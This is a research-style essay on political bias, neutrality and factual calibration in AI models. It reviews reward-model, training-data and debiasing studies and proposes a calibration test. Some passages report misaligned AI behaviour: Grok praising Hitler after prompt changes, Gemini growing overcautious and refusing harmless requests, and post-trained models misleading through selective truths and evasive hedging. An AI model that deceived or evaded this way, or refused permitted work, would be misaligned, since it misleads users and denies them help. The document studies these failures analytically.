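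Official statistics come from surveys and records that few private researchers could match, but early figures are often wrong. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimated that it had overcounted American jobs in March of that year by 911,000, or about 0.6%. The bureau found and published this error itself, which is a reason to trust it. Political interference is a worse problem. After Argentina's government replaced the staff responsible for its price index in 2007, the official inflation rate was about a third of the rate that the economist Alberto Cavallo calculated from supermarkets' online prices. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the BLS, Erika McEntarfer, hours after it cut its job estimates for May and June by 258,000, and called the numbers rigged without giving evidence. Her dismissal gives people a reason to check later figures against private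 data, though it doesn't make those figures wrong.

Panels of experts with opposing views are meant to remove the suspicion of bias. If people who want different answers agree on what a study shows, their politics probably doesn't explain the agreement. Forum AI recruits its experts from across the political spectrum for this reason. When a larger group of them still can't agree on a case, the majority decides. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that a different panel might set different standards. Whoever picks the panel also has a lot of power, since seating one climate sceptic for every climate scientist would itself create false balance.

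The social network X applies a similar idea to ordinary users. Its Community Notes feature attaches a correction to a post only if users who usually disagree with each other find the correction helpful. The think tank ISD analysed more than a year of these notes and found that the system often responds too slowly to fast-spreading false claims and has trouble with polarising topics, where agreement is hardest to get.

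Events can settle a question without any authority ruling on it. In November 2010 a group of mostly conservative economists and investors warned that the Federal Reserve's bond purchases risked inflation, which then averaged less than 2% a year over the next decade. In 2021 the Biden administration predicted that a rise in inflation would be temporary, and prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. But events usually come too late for the person asking, and they can't show what would have happened without a given policy, such as a tax cut.

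A cautious tester would therefore call evidence lopsided only when several of these sources agree. This test works for human-caused warming and for rent control's effect on rental supply. It would not work if all the sources shared a political slant, and a 2024 experiment gave some people reason to suspect they do.

### The finding that truth-trained models lean left

In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, reward models trained only to prefer true statements came to favour left-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases. The training data came from four sets of true and false statements:

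- TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt models to repeat common misconceptions;
- FEVER, which has claims about people, places and things taken from Wikipedia;
- SciQ, a set of science exam questions;
- 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study.

The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) on each set. They measured the models' political lean with matched pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market. Larger models usually leaned further left.

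Political content in the training sets could explain the lean, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it with keywords, checked the matches by hand and removed what they found, which was about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets. They also tested whether wording was responsible, for example because false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more negatives. A simple program that looks only at sequences of up to three words showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, but no clear pattern on the other three sets. Wording might therefore explain the lean in one of the four sets, and they left the cause in the other three open.

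Later researchers have often cited the finding as a possible reason why chatbots lean left. *IssueBench* (2025) found that every model it tested was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 20 issues. It mentions the earlier finding but concludes that its own results can't show the cause.

### Facts, labels or style

One explanation is that the facts favour the left. Hagendorff (2025) gives the strongest version in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that any model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In his view, harmlessness reflects progressive concerns with inclusion and fairness, and honesty requires a model to reject false claims about climate change and vaccines, which are more common on the far right. He thinks this probably explains Fulay and colleagues' result.

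The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. The truth-trained models' lean to the left was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, where the scientific consensus is much stronger, and they leaned right on the death penalty and taxes. Most of the statements the models scored were about policy or values, which no scientific consensus can settle. Hagendorff's factual examples both favour the left, but rent control would have been an example that favours the right.

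Another explanation is that the labels reflect their makers' politics. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 878 findings from leading economics and finance journals. They chose findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and the published result matched one side's expectation. Each model had to predict the published result. On average, the models were right 70% of the time when the result was the one interventionists would expect and 60% when it was the one free-marketeers would expect. Matching the questions for difficulty hardly changed the gap, which was largest in healthcare, at 20 percentage points, and smallest in trade, at 1 point.

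Guessing could produce this gap even if the models had no ideological bias. The published results favoured intervention in 58% of cases. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest in the same 58:42 proportion would score about 70% on results that favoured intervention and 60% on those that favoured free markets, almost exactly what Lee and colleagues found. The models may therefore have learned which way economists' results usually point. That pattern could reflect the economy, economists themselves or the questions they choose to study. The gap isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the results that favoured free markets.

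On X, the imbalance persists even when people from both sides have to agree on the labels, which suggests that biased labels don't fully explain it. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025) found that users flagged as misleading 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on the site. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the researchers concluded that Republicans would face more sanctions even if platforms replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes. However, users still choose which posts to check. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of people who ask AI models to check posts on X, found that members of both parties more often ask about posts by Republicans. It also found that professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time, which shows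 how rough such labels are.

The third explanation is that models learn a style or an identity instead of facts. Text that carefully corrects misconceptions may resemble the writing of academics and journalists, and a model that learns to prefer such writing may also pick up the writers' politics. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) showed that this kind of transfer happens. After training on 200 factually defensible but right-leaning answers about economics, GPT-4.1 moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes. Left-leaning answers moved it left, and fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the manner of a human-resources consultant, moved it left almost as far.

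Style mattered as well as content. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in the tone of an ordinary chatbot but kept the substance, the shift became smaller. Economics answers meant to be balanced moved the model slightly to the right. So careful, factual text doesn't always push a model left, and the direction may depend on the kind of person who typically writes it.

### What the models learned in pre-training

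A fourth possibility is that the models in the 2024 experiment already leaned left. Developers usually build a reward model from a pre-trained language model, whose training text includes a great deal of political writing. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variations of "Love" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. This shows that a reward model can keep values it did not get from its own training labels, although the differences here were not left-right ones.

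*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented models and used AI classifiers to sort the documents by political leaning. Only about 5% of pre-training documents and 2.5% of post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in pre-training and 4.5 to 6.3 in post-training. The classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

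The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, had about 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The lean that Fulay and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from Pythia's pre-training.

Across eight policy areas, the positions in the data closely matched those of the models trained on it, with an average correlation of 0.88. Ceron and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove causation, and the correlation for Pythia was weaker and not statistically significant. A count of documents also doesn't show whether they are accurate. A dataset could contain six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one because the facts support left-leaning positions, because people on the left write more, or because the developer's filters select for their style.

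An experiment that changes the training data gives stronger evidence. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, using the same 52,304 article topics. They then measured how often each copy accepted the arguments of left- and right-leaning users. The choice of encyclopedia moved the gap from 13.1 points in favour of left-leaning users to 1.2 points in favour of right-leaning ones. Training data can change a model's lean substantially, though most of these debates were about opinions rather than empirical questions.

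A repeat of the 2024 experiment with four changes would help separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts favour one side | Score only factual claims, including some where the evidence favours the right | The lean follows the evidence on each claim |
| The labels carry their makers' politics | Use labels from opposed experts or from later events | The lean shrinks |
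| The models learn a style | Rewrite the same facts in another tone | The lean changes |
| The lean comes from pre-training | Shuffle the true and false labels | The lean remains |

More than one explanation may be correct. The evidence is strongest for style and pre-training, because researchers have changed each and seen the model's values or politics change. It is weakest for the claim that the facts lean left in general.

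### The conservative objection

Many conservatives would say that this approach favours the left, because most of the people who write the reviews, sit on the panels and sign the consensus statements are left-wing. Langbert, Quain and Klein (2016) looked up the voter registrations of 7,243 professors at 40 leading American universities and found 11.5 Democrats for every Republican. The ratio was 4.5 to 1 in economics, 17 to 1 in psychology and more than 33 to 1 in history.

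Researchers' politics can affect their results even when no one cheats. George Borjas and Nate Breznau (2024) re-examined an experiment in which 71 research teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find more positive effects than teams that opposed it, largely because they analysed the data differently. A review that pools such studies will be biased toward the views of whichever group is larger, and reviewers who share those views may not notice.

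Deferring to these institutions is also a political stance. In a 2024 Pew survey, 88% of Democrats but only 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. A model that settles every dispute by citing scientific bodies adopts a habit more common in one party. If those bodies later reverse themselves, as the paediatricians did on peanuts, the model will have told people who were right that they were wrong.

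The objection that deference isn't neutral is correct, but refusing to defer isn't neutral either. A developer who discounted academic findings because academics lean left would also have to discount the finding on rent control, where economists, who lean left, overwhelmingly reject the left's position. Psychologists lean further left, and many of them did the research that weakened the case for tests of unconscious bias. A field's politics doesn't determine its conclusions, at least when the data are good.

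The objection is strongest when researchers have many defensible ways to analyse the data, when outsiders can't see the data, or when disagreeing could damage a career. A tester can check whether these conditions hold and whether independent kinds of evidence agree. Human-caused warming does well on these checks because satellites, thermometers and ocean measurements all show warming and critics can download the data. A statement signed by many experts does less well if it cites little evidence that outsiders can examine.

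### The origin of COVID-19

Experts announced a consensus on the origin of COVID-19 very early. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the statement didn't disclose this. In March, five scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Messages that a congressional committee later released show that some of the five had considered a laboratory accident a serious possibility a few weeks earlier. They say that new data changed their minds. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

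Conservatives who objected at the time were right that the scientists were more confident than the evidence justified, but that doesn't mean the virus came from a laboratory. Many early cases clustered around a market that sold live animals, and swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and China has withheld records that could help settle the question.

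In a 2024 survey, 168 experts gave a natural origin of COVID-19 an average probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. An advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak. American intelligence agencies disagree, and most of their judgments are made with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA joined those that lean towards a laboratory.

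The White House went to the opposite extreme in April 2025, when it replaced a government website about COVID-19 with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. Suppose the evidence supports a 25% probability of a laboratory accident. A model that followed the 2020 statements and put the probability at 1% would incur an extra Brier penalty of about 0.06, compared with about 0.55 for a model that followed the White House and put it at 99%. If the evidence instead supports 50%, the extra penalty would be about 0.24 for both models.

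A model that deferred to prominent scientists in 2020 or to the government in 2025 would have been overconfident about the origin of COVID-19. Checking the evidence behind the 2020 statements would have helped by showing that the scientists had no access to the Wuhan laboratory's records and no infected animal. A model could honestly have answered that a natural origin was more likely but that nobody had ruled out a laboratory accident.

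### When the buyer is a party to the dispute

The government that judges whether a model is truthful also takes sides on some factual questions. Its official statements have sometimes gone against the weight of the evidence.

For years, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On November 19, 2025, the agency rewrote the page to call this "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change. The agency kept the old heading but added an asterisk, with a note attributing this to an agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee.

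The CDC's new page is right that researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine much more than the others that infants receive. But the evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is strong. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had the MMR vaccine were 7% less likely to receive an autism diagnosis, with a margin of error from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. Another Danish study (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) covered 1.2 million children and found no increase in autism with greater exposure to the aluminium in early-childhood vaccines. No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so almost no safety claim would count as evidence-based by the CDC's new standard.

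Two other cases from 2025 are similar:

- In September, Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol (paracetamol) because of a supposed link with autism. On the same day, the Food and Drug Administration acknowledged that nobody had established a causal link. A Swedish study of 2.5 million children (Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) had found a slightly higher risk of autism at first, but it disappeared when the researchers compared siblings.
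- In July, the Energy Department published a report by five researchers, chosen by its secretary, who argued that mainstream science exaggerates the dangers of climate change. More than 85 scientists responded with a detailed rebuttal. This is the same department whose contract clause forbids models to disfavour any "viewpoint".

Democratic administrations have done this too. In July 2021 President Biden said vaccinated people would not get COVID-19, although his health agencies were already recording cases among them.

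The Trump administration set its own standard for such statements in *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that Trump signed in May 2025. The order directs agencies to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance. Their communications must match the results of their analysis and should convey how much uncertainty there is. The order also discourages agencies from relying on highly unlikely scenarios. This standard is close to the definition of honesty used here, and the CDC's page fails it because it mentions uncertainty without saying how small it is. The order's weakness is enforcement, because each agency's head chooses the official who handles alleged violations, and Kennedy heads the CDC's parent department.

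Neither the Unbiased AI Principles nor OMB's guidance requires a model's answers to agree with official statements. A vendor can cite the truth-seeking principle and the Gold Standard order to defend a chatbot's answer that vaccines do not cause autism. But the officer who hears a complaint about that answer may work for the department that published the opposite. The vendor also may not control the answer, because agencies often connect a chatbot to their own web pages, and the model may repeat what they contain. Checks on source quality might not help, because Goldfarb and colleagues' judge mainly sorts sources by type and would probably give a CDC page the same rating before and after the page changed.

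A model can handle most of these disputes by reporting the official position and the evidence separately. If asked about vaccines and autism, it could say that since November 2025 the CDC's website has questioned the claim that there is no link, and that large studies have found no link. That answer gives the government's view accurately without adopting it. To have such answers judged fairly, an agency would need to give the job to people it did not appoint and set their standards before anyone knows which answers the agency will dislike.

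## What pushing a model towards neutrality does to its accuracy

Whoever judges the evidence, a developer that wants to meet a neutrality requirement may have to change its model, and the change can affect more than the slant. Suppose a model calls rent control a ruinous left-wing policy that destroys rental housing. Training or instructions could make that answer less slanted in three ways:

- **Accuracy holds:** "Rent control reduces the supply of rental housing, though tenants who already have controlled apartments benefit."
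- **The model says less:** "Rent control limits how much landlords can charge. It remains a much-debated policy."
- **The model softens a true claim:** "Some economists think rent control may affect the supply of rental housing."

A test that measures only slant could pass all three answers. To tell them apart, a tester also has to measure how much information each answer gives the user and whether its confidence matches the evidence.

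### Consistency training

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce slant without making a model evasive. They were most concerned about slant that readers can't detect from a single answer. For example, when asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed its harms at length, but when asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and mostly blamed particular governments, movements and interpretations.

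The test uses 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asks the model to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong. One AI judge compares the framing of the two answers, using a list of 38 manipulation techniques. Another scores how helpful each answer is. Both scores are necessary because a model could score well on even framing by hedging every answer, or on helpfulness by adopting whatever view the user asks for.

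The training has five steps:

1. An AI model goes through Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and keeps about 500 topics with a clear left-right divide.
2. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes two answers to "Tell me about [topic]", one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. Its instructions forbid incorrect claims in either.
3. The model in training answers the same request. A judge places its answer on a five-point scale between the two spun answers and separately scores its substance.
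4. The model also answers 500 requests such as "Tell me how bad [a policy] is", which a judge scores only for helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

The substance score in step 3 discourages two kinds of evasion: bland, encyclopedia-style summaries, and longer answers that list facts for both sides but give no verdict, ending with a phrase like "this remains a significant debate". The reward is the bias score multiplied by the substance score, so an answer with no substance gets no reward.

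| Answer | Bias score | Substance score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with evidence and a real conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted, with evidence and a real conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced, but refuses a verdict | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted, with evidence and a real conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced, but only a bland summary | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, and compared it with larger commercial models. The last column shows scores on Anthropic's paired prompts, which they did not use in training.

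| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model became less slanted without saying less. It still had the best average of the first two scores when three other AI models acted as judges. But a framing score of 61.5% means the judge still detected some bias in at least 38% of the pairs.

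These results don't show whether the model stayed accurate. Phan and colleagues reported no scores for factual accuracy, general ability or calibration, and their measure of helpfulness covers only political requests. They expect the training to leave consensus positions unchanged but did not test this.

The reward could make the model less accurate on lopsided questions. An accurate answer to such a question may resemble one of the two spun answers more than the other. If the judge then calls it somewhat slanted, its reward falls from 12 to 6, and the model could recover the difference by softening the claim. Banning incorrect claims from the spun answers and including false balance among the 38 techniques both reduce this risk, but it is unclear by how much.

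The helpfulness score could also encourage a model to make things up. To score well, an answer must include specifics such as statistics, dates or quotations, but the judge is not told to check whether they are true. The reward also penalises refusals. In *TruthRL* (2025), an experiment on reinforcement learning for truthfulness, penalising a model for declining to answer made it produce more false answers. Rewarding it for declining made it decline too often, and neither rewarding nor penalising it for declining worked best.

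Training also moved the model's choices between policies towards the centre, although its reward did not target them. They went from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training could also have changed the model's confidence in claims associated with one political side.

### Instructions compared with training

Instructing a model takes fewer resources than training it, but seems more likely to make it say less. Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on Claude's website. The framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Part of the fall may reflect how the judge defines helpfulness. The instructions tell Claude to end persuasive writing with opposing views, and the judge marks an answer down if it discusses them at length.

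A Google team found a similar loss with an older model, PaLM 2 (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*). They measured neutrality and two signs of quality: whether an answer gave supporting details and whether it oversimplified. They first told the model to be neutral, then also trained it on 300 answers that people had written and rated.

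| PaLM 2 | Neutral answers | Answers with supporting details | Oversimplified answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or training | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| Instruction only | 81% | 37% | 58% |
| Instruction and training | 99% | 85% | 8% |

The instruction doubled the share of neutral answers but made them less informative. Training more than made up for that loss, and results were similar on 30 topics that the training had not covered.

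More detailed answers aren't necessarily more accurate. One of the trained model's published answers incorrectly describes a 2019 Supreme Court decision as ruling that partisan gerrymandering is not unconstitutional. The Court held that federal courts cannot decide partisan gerrymandering claims. The answer would still count as having supporting details, because that measure does not check whether the details are correct.

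Hoffmann and colleagues also deliberately gave quantitative studies the same weight as widespread moral views, which is reasonable for a question like whether to lower the drinking age. They left out every topic with a scientific consensus, so their results don't show what the same training would do to an answer about global warming.

### Debiasing studies that measured accuracy

Removing a bias can make a model more accurate if the bias was causing errors. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a correction for models that choose the better-known answer to a multiple-choice question even when it is wrong. On questions designed to exploit this bias, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 percentage points across eight models. It also improved calibration, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 0.19 to 0.06 for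 Llama-3-8B. Where popularity did not conflict with the truth, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points.

Some political slants may be errors of this kind. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models on questions that contained false claims about German parties. GPT rejected falsehoods about the far-right AfD more readily than those about other parties, even where it had little knowledge of the subject. A model that rejects claims without having the relevant facts will probably reject some true ones too, so correcting this could make it more neutral and more accurate.

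Other studies measure either accuracy or political bias, but not both. *BiasGRPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reduce social bias in a 3-billion-parameter model and maintained its performance on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) reduced political bias by adjusting the numbers inside models as they generated text, but scored the quality of the responses rather than their accuracy.

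Anthropic's and OpenAI's own bias tests don't measure factual accuracy either. Anthropic's uses paired prompts to measure how evenly a model treats opposing requests, and OpenAI's looks for five kinds of political bias.

### Whether models soften true claims

Indirect evidence suggests that training can make models vaguer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, made models more likely to mislead people with selective but true statements. It also found that models often used weasel words in political contexts. This training aimed to please human raters, not to make models neutral, but neutrality training that relies on raters could have the same effect.

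The judge for Phan and colleagues' framing score has only three levels to choose from, so it could easily miss such softening. When Cheon had a judge score answers about science for false balance from 0 to 3, the scores hardly changed as users became more sceptical. A finer measure of the same answers did detect changes, though mostly towards firmer language rather than softer.

A model that softens an answer may still have the underlying knowledge. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The trained model gave politically balanced answers but kept the internal patterns that represented partisanship. Post-training had stopped those patterns from affecting what the model wrote. If factual knowledge survives in the same way, a model that softens a true claim is failing at honesty rather than lacking knowledge.

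The most encouraging evidence comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), which ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems already in use, varying the user's apparent politics. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, while Claude refused with nearly everyone except strong conservatives, with whom it took a position 35% of the time. But on climate change, five of the six systems kept to their position whatever the user's politics. So a model can decline to take sides on values and still be firm about facts. Climate change is an easy case, though, because the consensus is so well known, and a model might be less firm about rent control.

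These studies suggest that training can reduce slant without making a model say less. They also show that instructions alone can reduce slant partly by making answers less detailed or less helpful. It remains unknown whether neutrality training makes models state true claims less firmly, because no published study appears to have measured calibration before and after such training on factual claims associated with one political side. The work on popular answers shows that such measurements are practical.

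### Gemini's historical images

The executive order's example of popes and Vikings comes from the best-known case of political steering that damaged accuracy. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers from 1943, among other errors. Within days, Google stopped the model from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

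Showing a range of people makes sense when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, because doctors vary. Gemini also showed a range of people when asked for a German soldier from 1943, although a much narrower range would have been accurate. A chatbot told to present two sides of every political question could make the same mistake with global warming.

The case shows that a developer can cause factual errors by aiming for balance without checking whether the facts allow it. But Google was adjusting the race and sex of people in pictures, not the slant of written answers, so the case doesn't show that political neutrality has the same effect.

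### Grok's prompt changes

In June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it. Most counts of political killings in that period support Grok's answer, at least on deaths.

In early July, xAI used Grok's system prompt to tell it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims, but later blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok answered.

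Because several instructions changed at about the same time, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The episode still shows that a few lines of text can change a model far more than its developer intends, and that asking for well-substantiated claims is not enough to prevent this. It is weak evidence about neutrality, because xAI told Grok to distrust one group of sources and to be provocative, not to hold both sides to the same standard.

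A later prompt, quoted in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), came closer to asking for neutrality. It lets Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Khetan and Khetan put eight models through political role-plays and had AI judges score the values they expressed, from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Grok's average of −8 was the closest to zero, and the other seven models averaged between 25 and 39. But the judges gave 16 to a reply written to be balanced. Relative to that score, Grok was about as far to the right as Llama, the most left-leaning model, was to the left. Grok's scores also varied far more between scenarios than most other models' did.

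Grok writes an encyclopedia called Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that its articles on members of Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite a smaller share of high-quality sources than Wikipedia's, and a larger share of low-quality ones. Weaker sources make errors more likely, but the comparison did not check whether the articles were true.

Grok was also the exception in Timoneda's test on climate change, accommodating sceptics more than any other system did. Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. The average position across all users barely changed, so an agency that checked only the average would have missed the difference.

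## A test that measures calibration and neutrality together

Political bias tests rarely check accuracy, and accuracy tests rarely compare one side's claims with the other's. A model could do well on both kinds of test and still be overconfident about one side's claims. A tester could catch this by scoring the model's calibration separately for each side's claims.

### A definition with three conditions

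For this purpose, a model is both honest and neutral if it meets three conditions:

- **Equal calibration:** on factual claims, the model is well calibrated on each side's claims, and equally so.
- **Label independence:** its stated confidence does not change when the political label changes and the evidence stays the same.
- **Fair presentation:** on value questions, it represents the main positions fairly and gives no verdict unless the user asks for one.

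To measure equal calibration, let c again be the model's stated confidence in a claim and y the outcome, 1 for true and 0 for false. A side's calibration error E is the average of c − y over its claims, and the calibration gap is

G = E(side A) − E(side B).

If G is positive, the model gives side A's claims too much credit compared with side B's. The error on each side must also be small, because a model that overstated every claim by 20 points would have a gap of zero. Overstated and understated claims can also cancel out within a side, so the tester should repeat the calculation for each confidence band, such as 70–90%.

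Equal calibration isn't enough by itself. If 70% of side A's claims and 50% of side B's are true, a model could be equally calibrated on both sides by stating 70% for every claim from side A and 50% for every claim from side B. Label independence rules this out. The tester should also set a maximum Brier score, since this model would score 0.23, compared with 0.09 for a calibrated model that can sort the claims into those that are 90% likely to be true and those that are 10% likely.

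A model can meet all three conditions if its evidence is good enough that party labels add no information. It can then state the probability the evidence supports, whichever side makes the claim, and be calibrated on both sides. Fair presentation applies only to questions that evidence can't settle, so it can't conflict with the other two conditions. When labels still carry some information, equal calibration and label independence can conflict slightly, which is a reason to allow a tolerance of a few points.

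The definition doesn't require a model to agree equally with both sides. In the example, an honest model's average confidence would be 70% for side A and 50% for side B. Nor does the definition guarantee equal approval, since people who doubt human-caused warming will probably dislike an answer that puts it at 99%. But approval from both sides is still a good measure of fair presentation, which has no correct answer that a model could abandon to win approval. Stray and colleagues note that nobody has argued that the alternatives, scoring zero on a political quiz or matching public opinion, are neutral.

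### What existing tests measure

The nearest existing test is Forum AI's *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which put 3,135 political prompts to four models and scored the answers for neutrality, accuracy and source quality.

| Model, as of May 2026 | Answers judged neutral | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% |
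| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model but ranked third on neutrality. Claude ranked third on accuracy and was nearly the most neutral, so an agency's ranking of the models would depend on which measure it used. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from length, because one false claim fails the whole answer and Claude made about 17 checkable claims per answer, compared with GPT-5.5's 14. But Claude's claims were also false more often (4.3%, compared with 0.85% for GPT-5.5).

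These accuracy scores don't show whether the errors favour one side. They also don't measure confidence, since the raters marked each claim true or false and counted ambiguous ones as true. A vague answer could score well because it contains little that is clearly false.

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing label independence. They gave three models short passages about German and Dutch parties' positions in the 2025 elections, then asked where a party stood. In one version, they replaced the party's name with a label such as "Party A" and kept the evidence the same. They penalised both false certainty and false uncertainty.

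When the evidence was clear, the models scored 94–99% on all the German parties. The gaps grew when Peters and colleagues made the evidence vague or contradictory or removed it. With no evidence, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others, and it often answered from memory. Anonymous labels had little effect on most scores when the evidence was clear, though GPT-5.4 softened German parties' rhetoric less when it couldn't see their names. A label test should therefore include weak and conflicting evidence. AI judges did all the scoring, and the questions were about what parties believe, not whether they are right.

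Models can be much less accurate about one side than the other. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates of the 2024 presidential candidates' popularity with polls. Opinion of Kamala Harris was almost evenly split, but many models put her favourable share at 60–80% or more. Their errors on Donald Trump were smaller, at 5–10%, and went in different directions depending on the poll. Skewed training data could explain this without any ideological preference, but a user who relied on the estimates would be misled either way.

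### Collecting the claims

The tester first asks one team from each side to nominate factual claims. Each team includes claims that its own side makes and claims that it thinks the other side gets wrong. The claims must be specific enough to check, such as "this city will have fewer rental apartments in two years" rather than "rent control is a disaster."

The tester then draws a random sample of claims and puts each into plain language, because *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically contested terms shift a model's stance even when the underlying question stays the same. A workable rule from the labelling guide in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is that neutral wording names an issue without adopting either side's framing. Under this rule, "abortion" is neutral, a question about protecting "abortion rights" leans left, and one about protecting "gun rights" leans right.

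To decide which side a claim belongs to, the tester can ask a sample of Democrats and Republicans whether they think it is true, and assign it to the party where more members believe it, if the gap is at least, say, 15 percentage points. That way, neither the developer nor the agency decides which claims are political. Adding the opposite of every claim would not double the effective sample, because a consistent model that gives a claim an 80% probability must give its opposite 20%.

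### Finding the answers

The test works best when it scores the model on events that happen after its training. Suppose supporters of a tariff predict that factory employment will rise within a year, and opponents predict that import prices will rise by more than 3%. The model gives each prediction a probability, and official figures later show whether each one came true.

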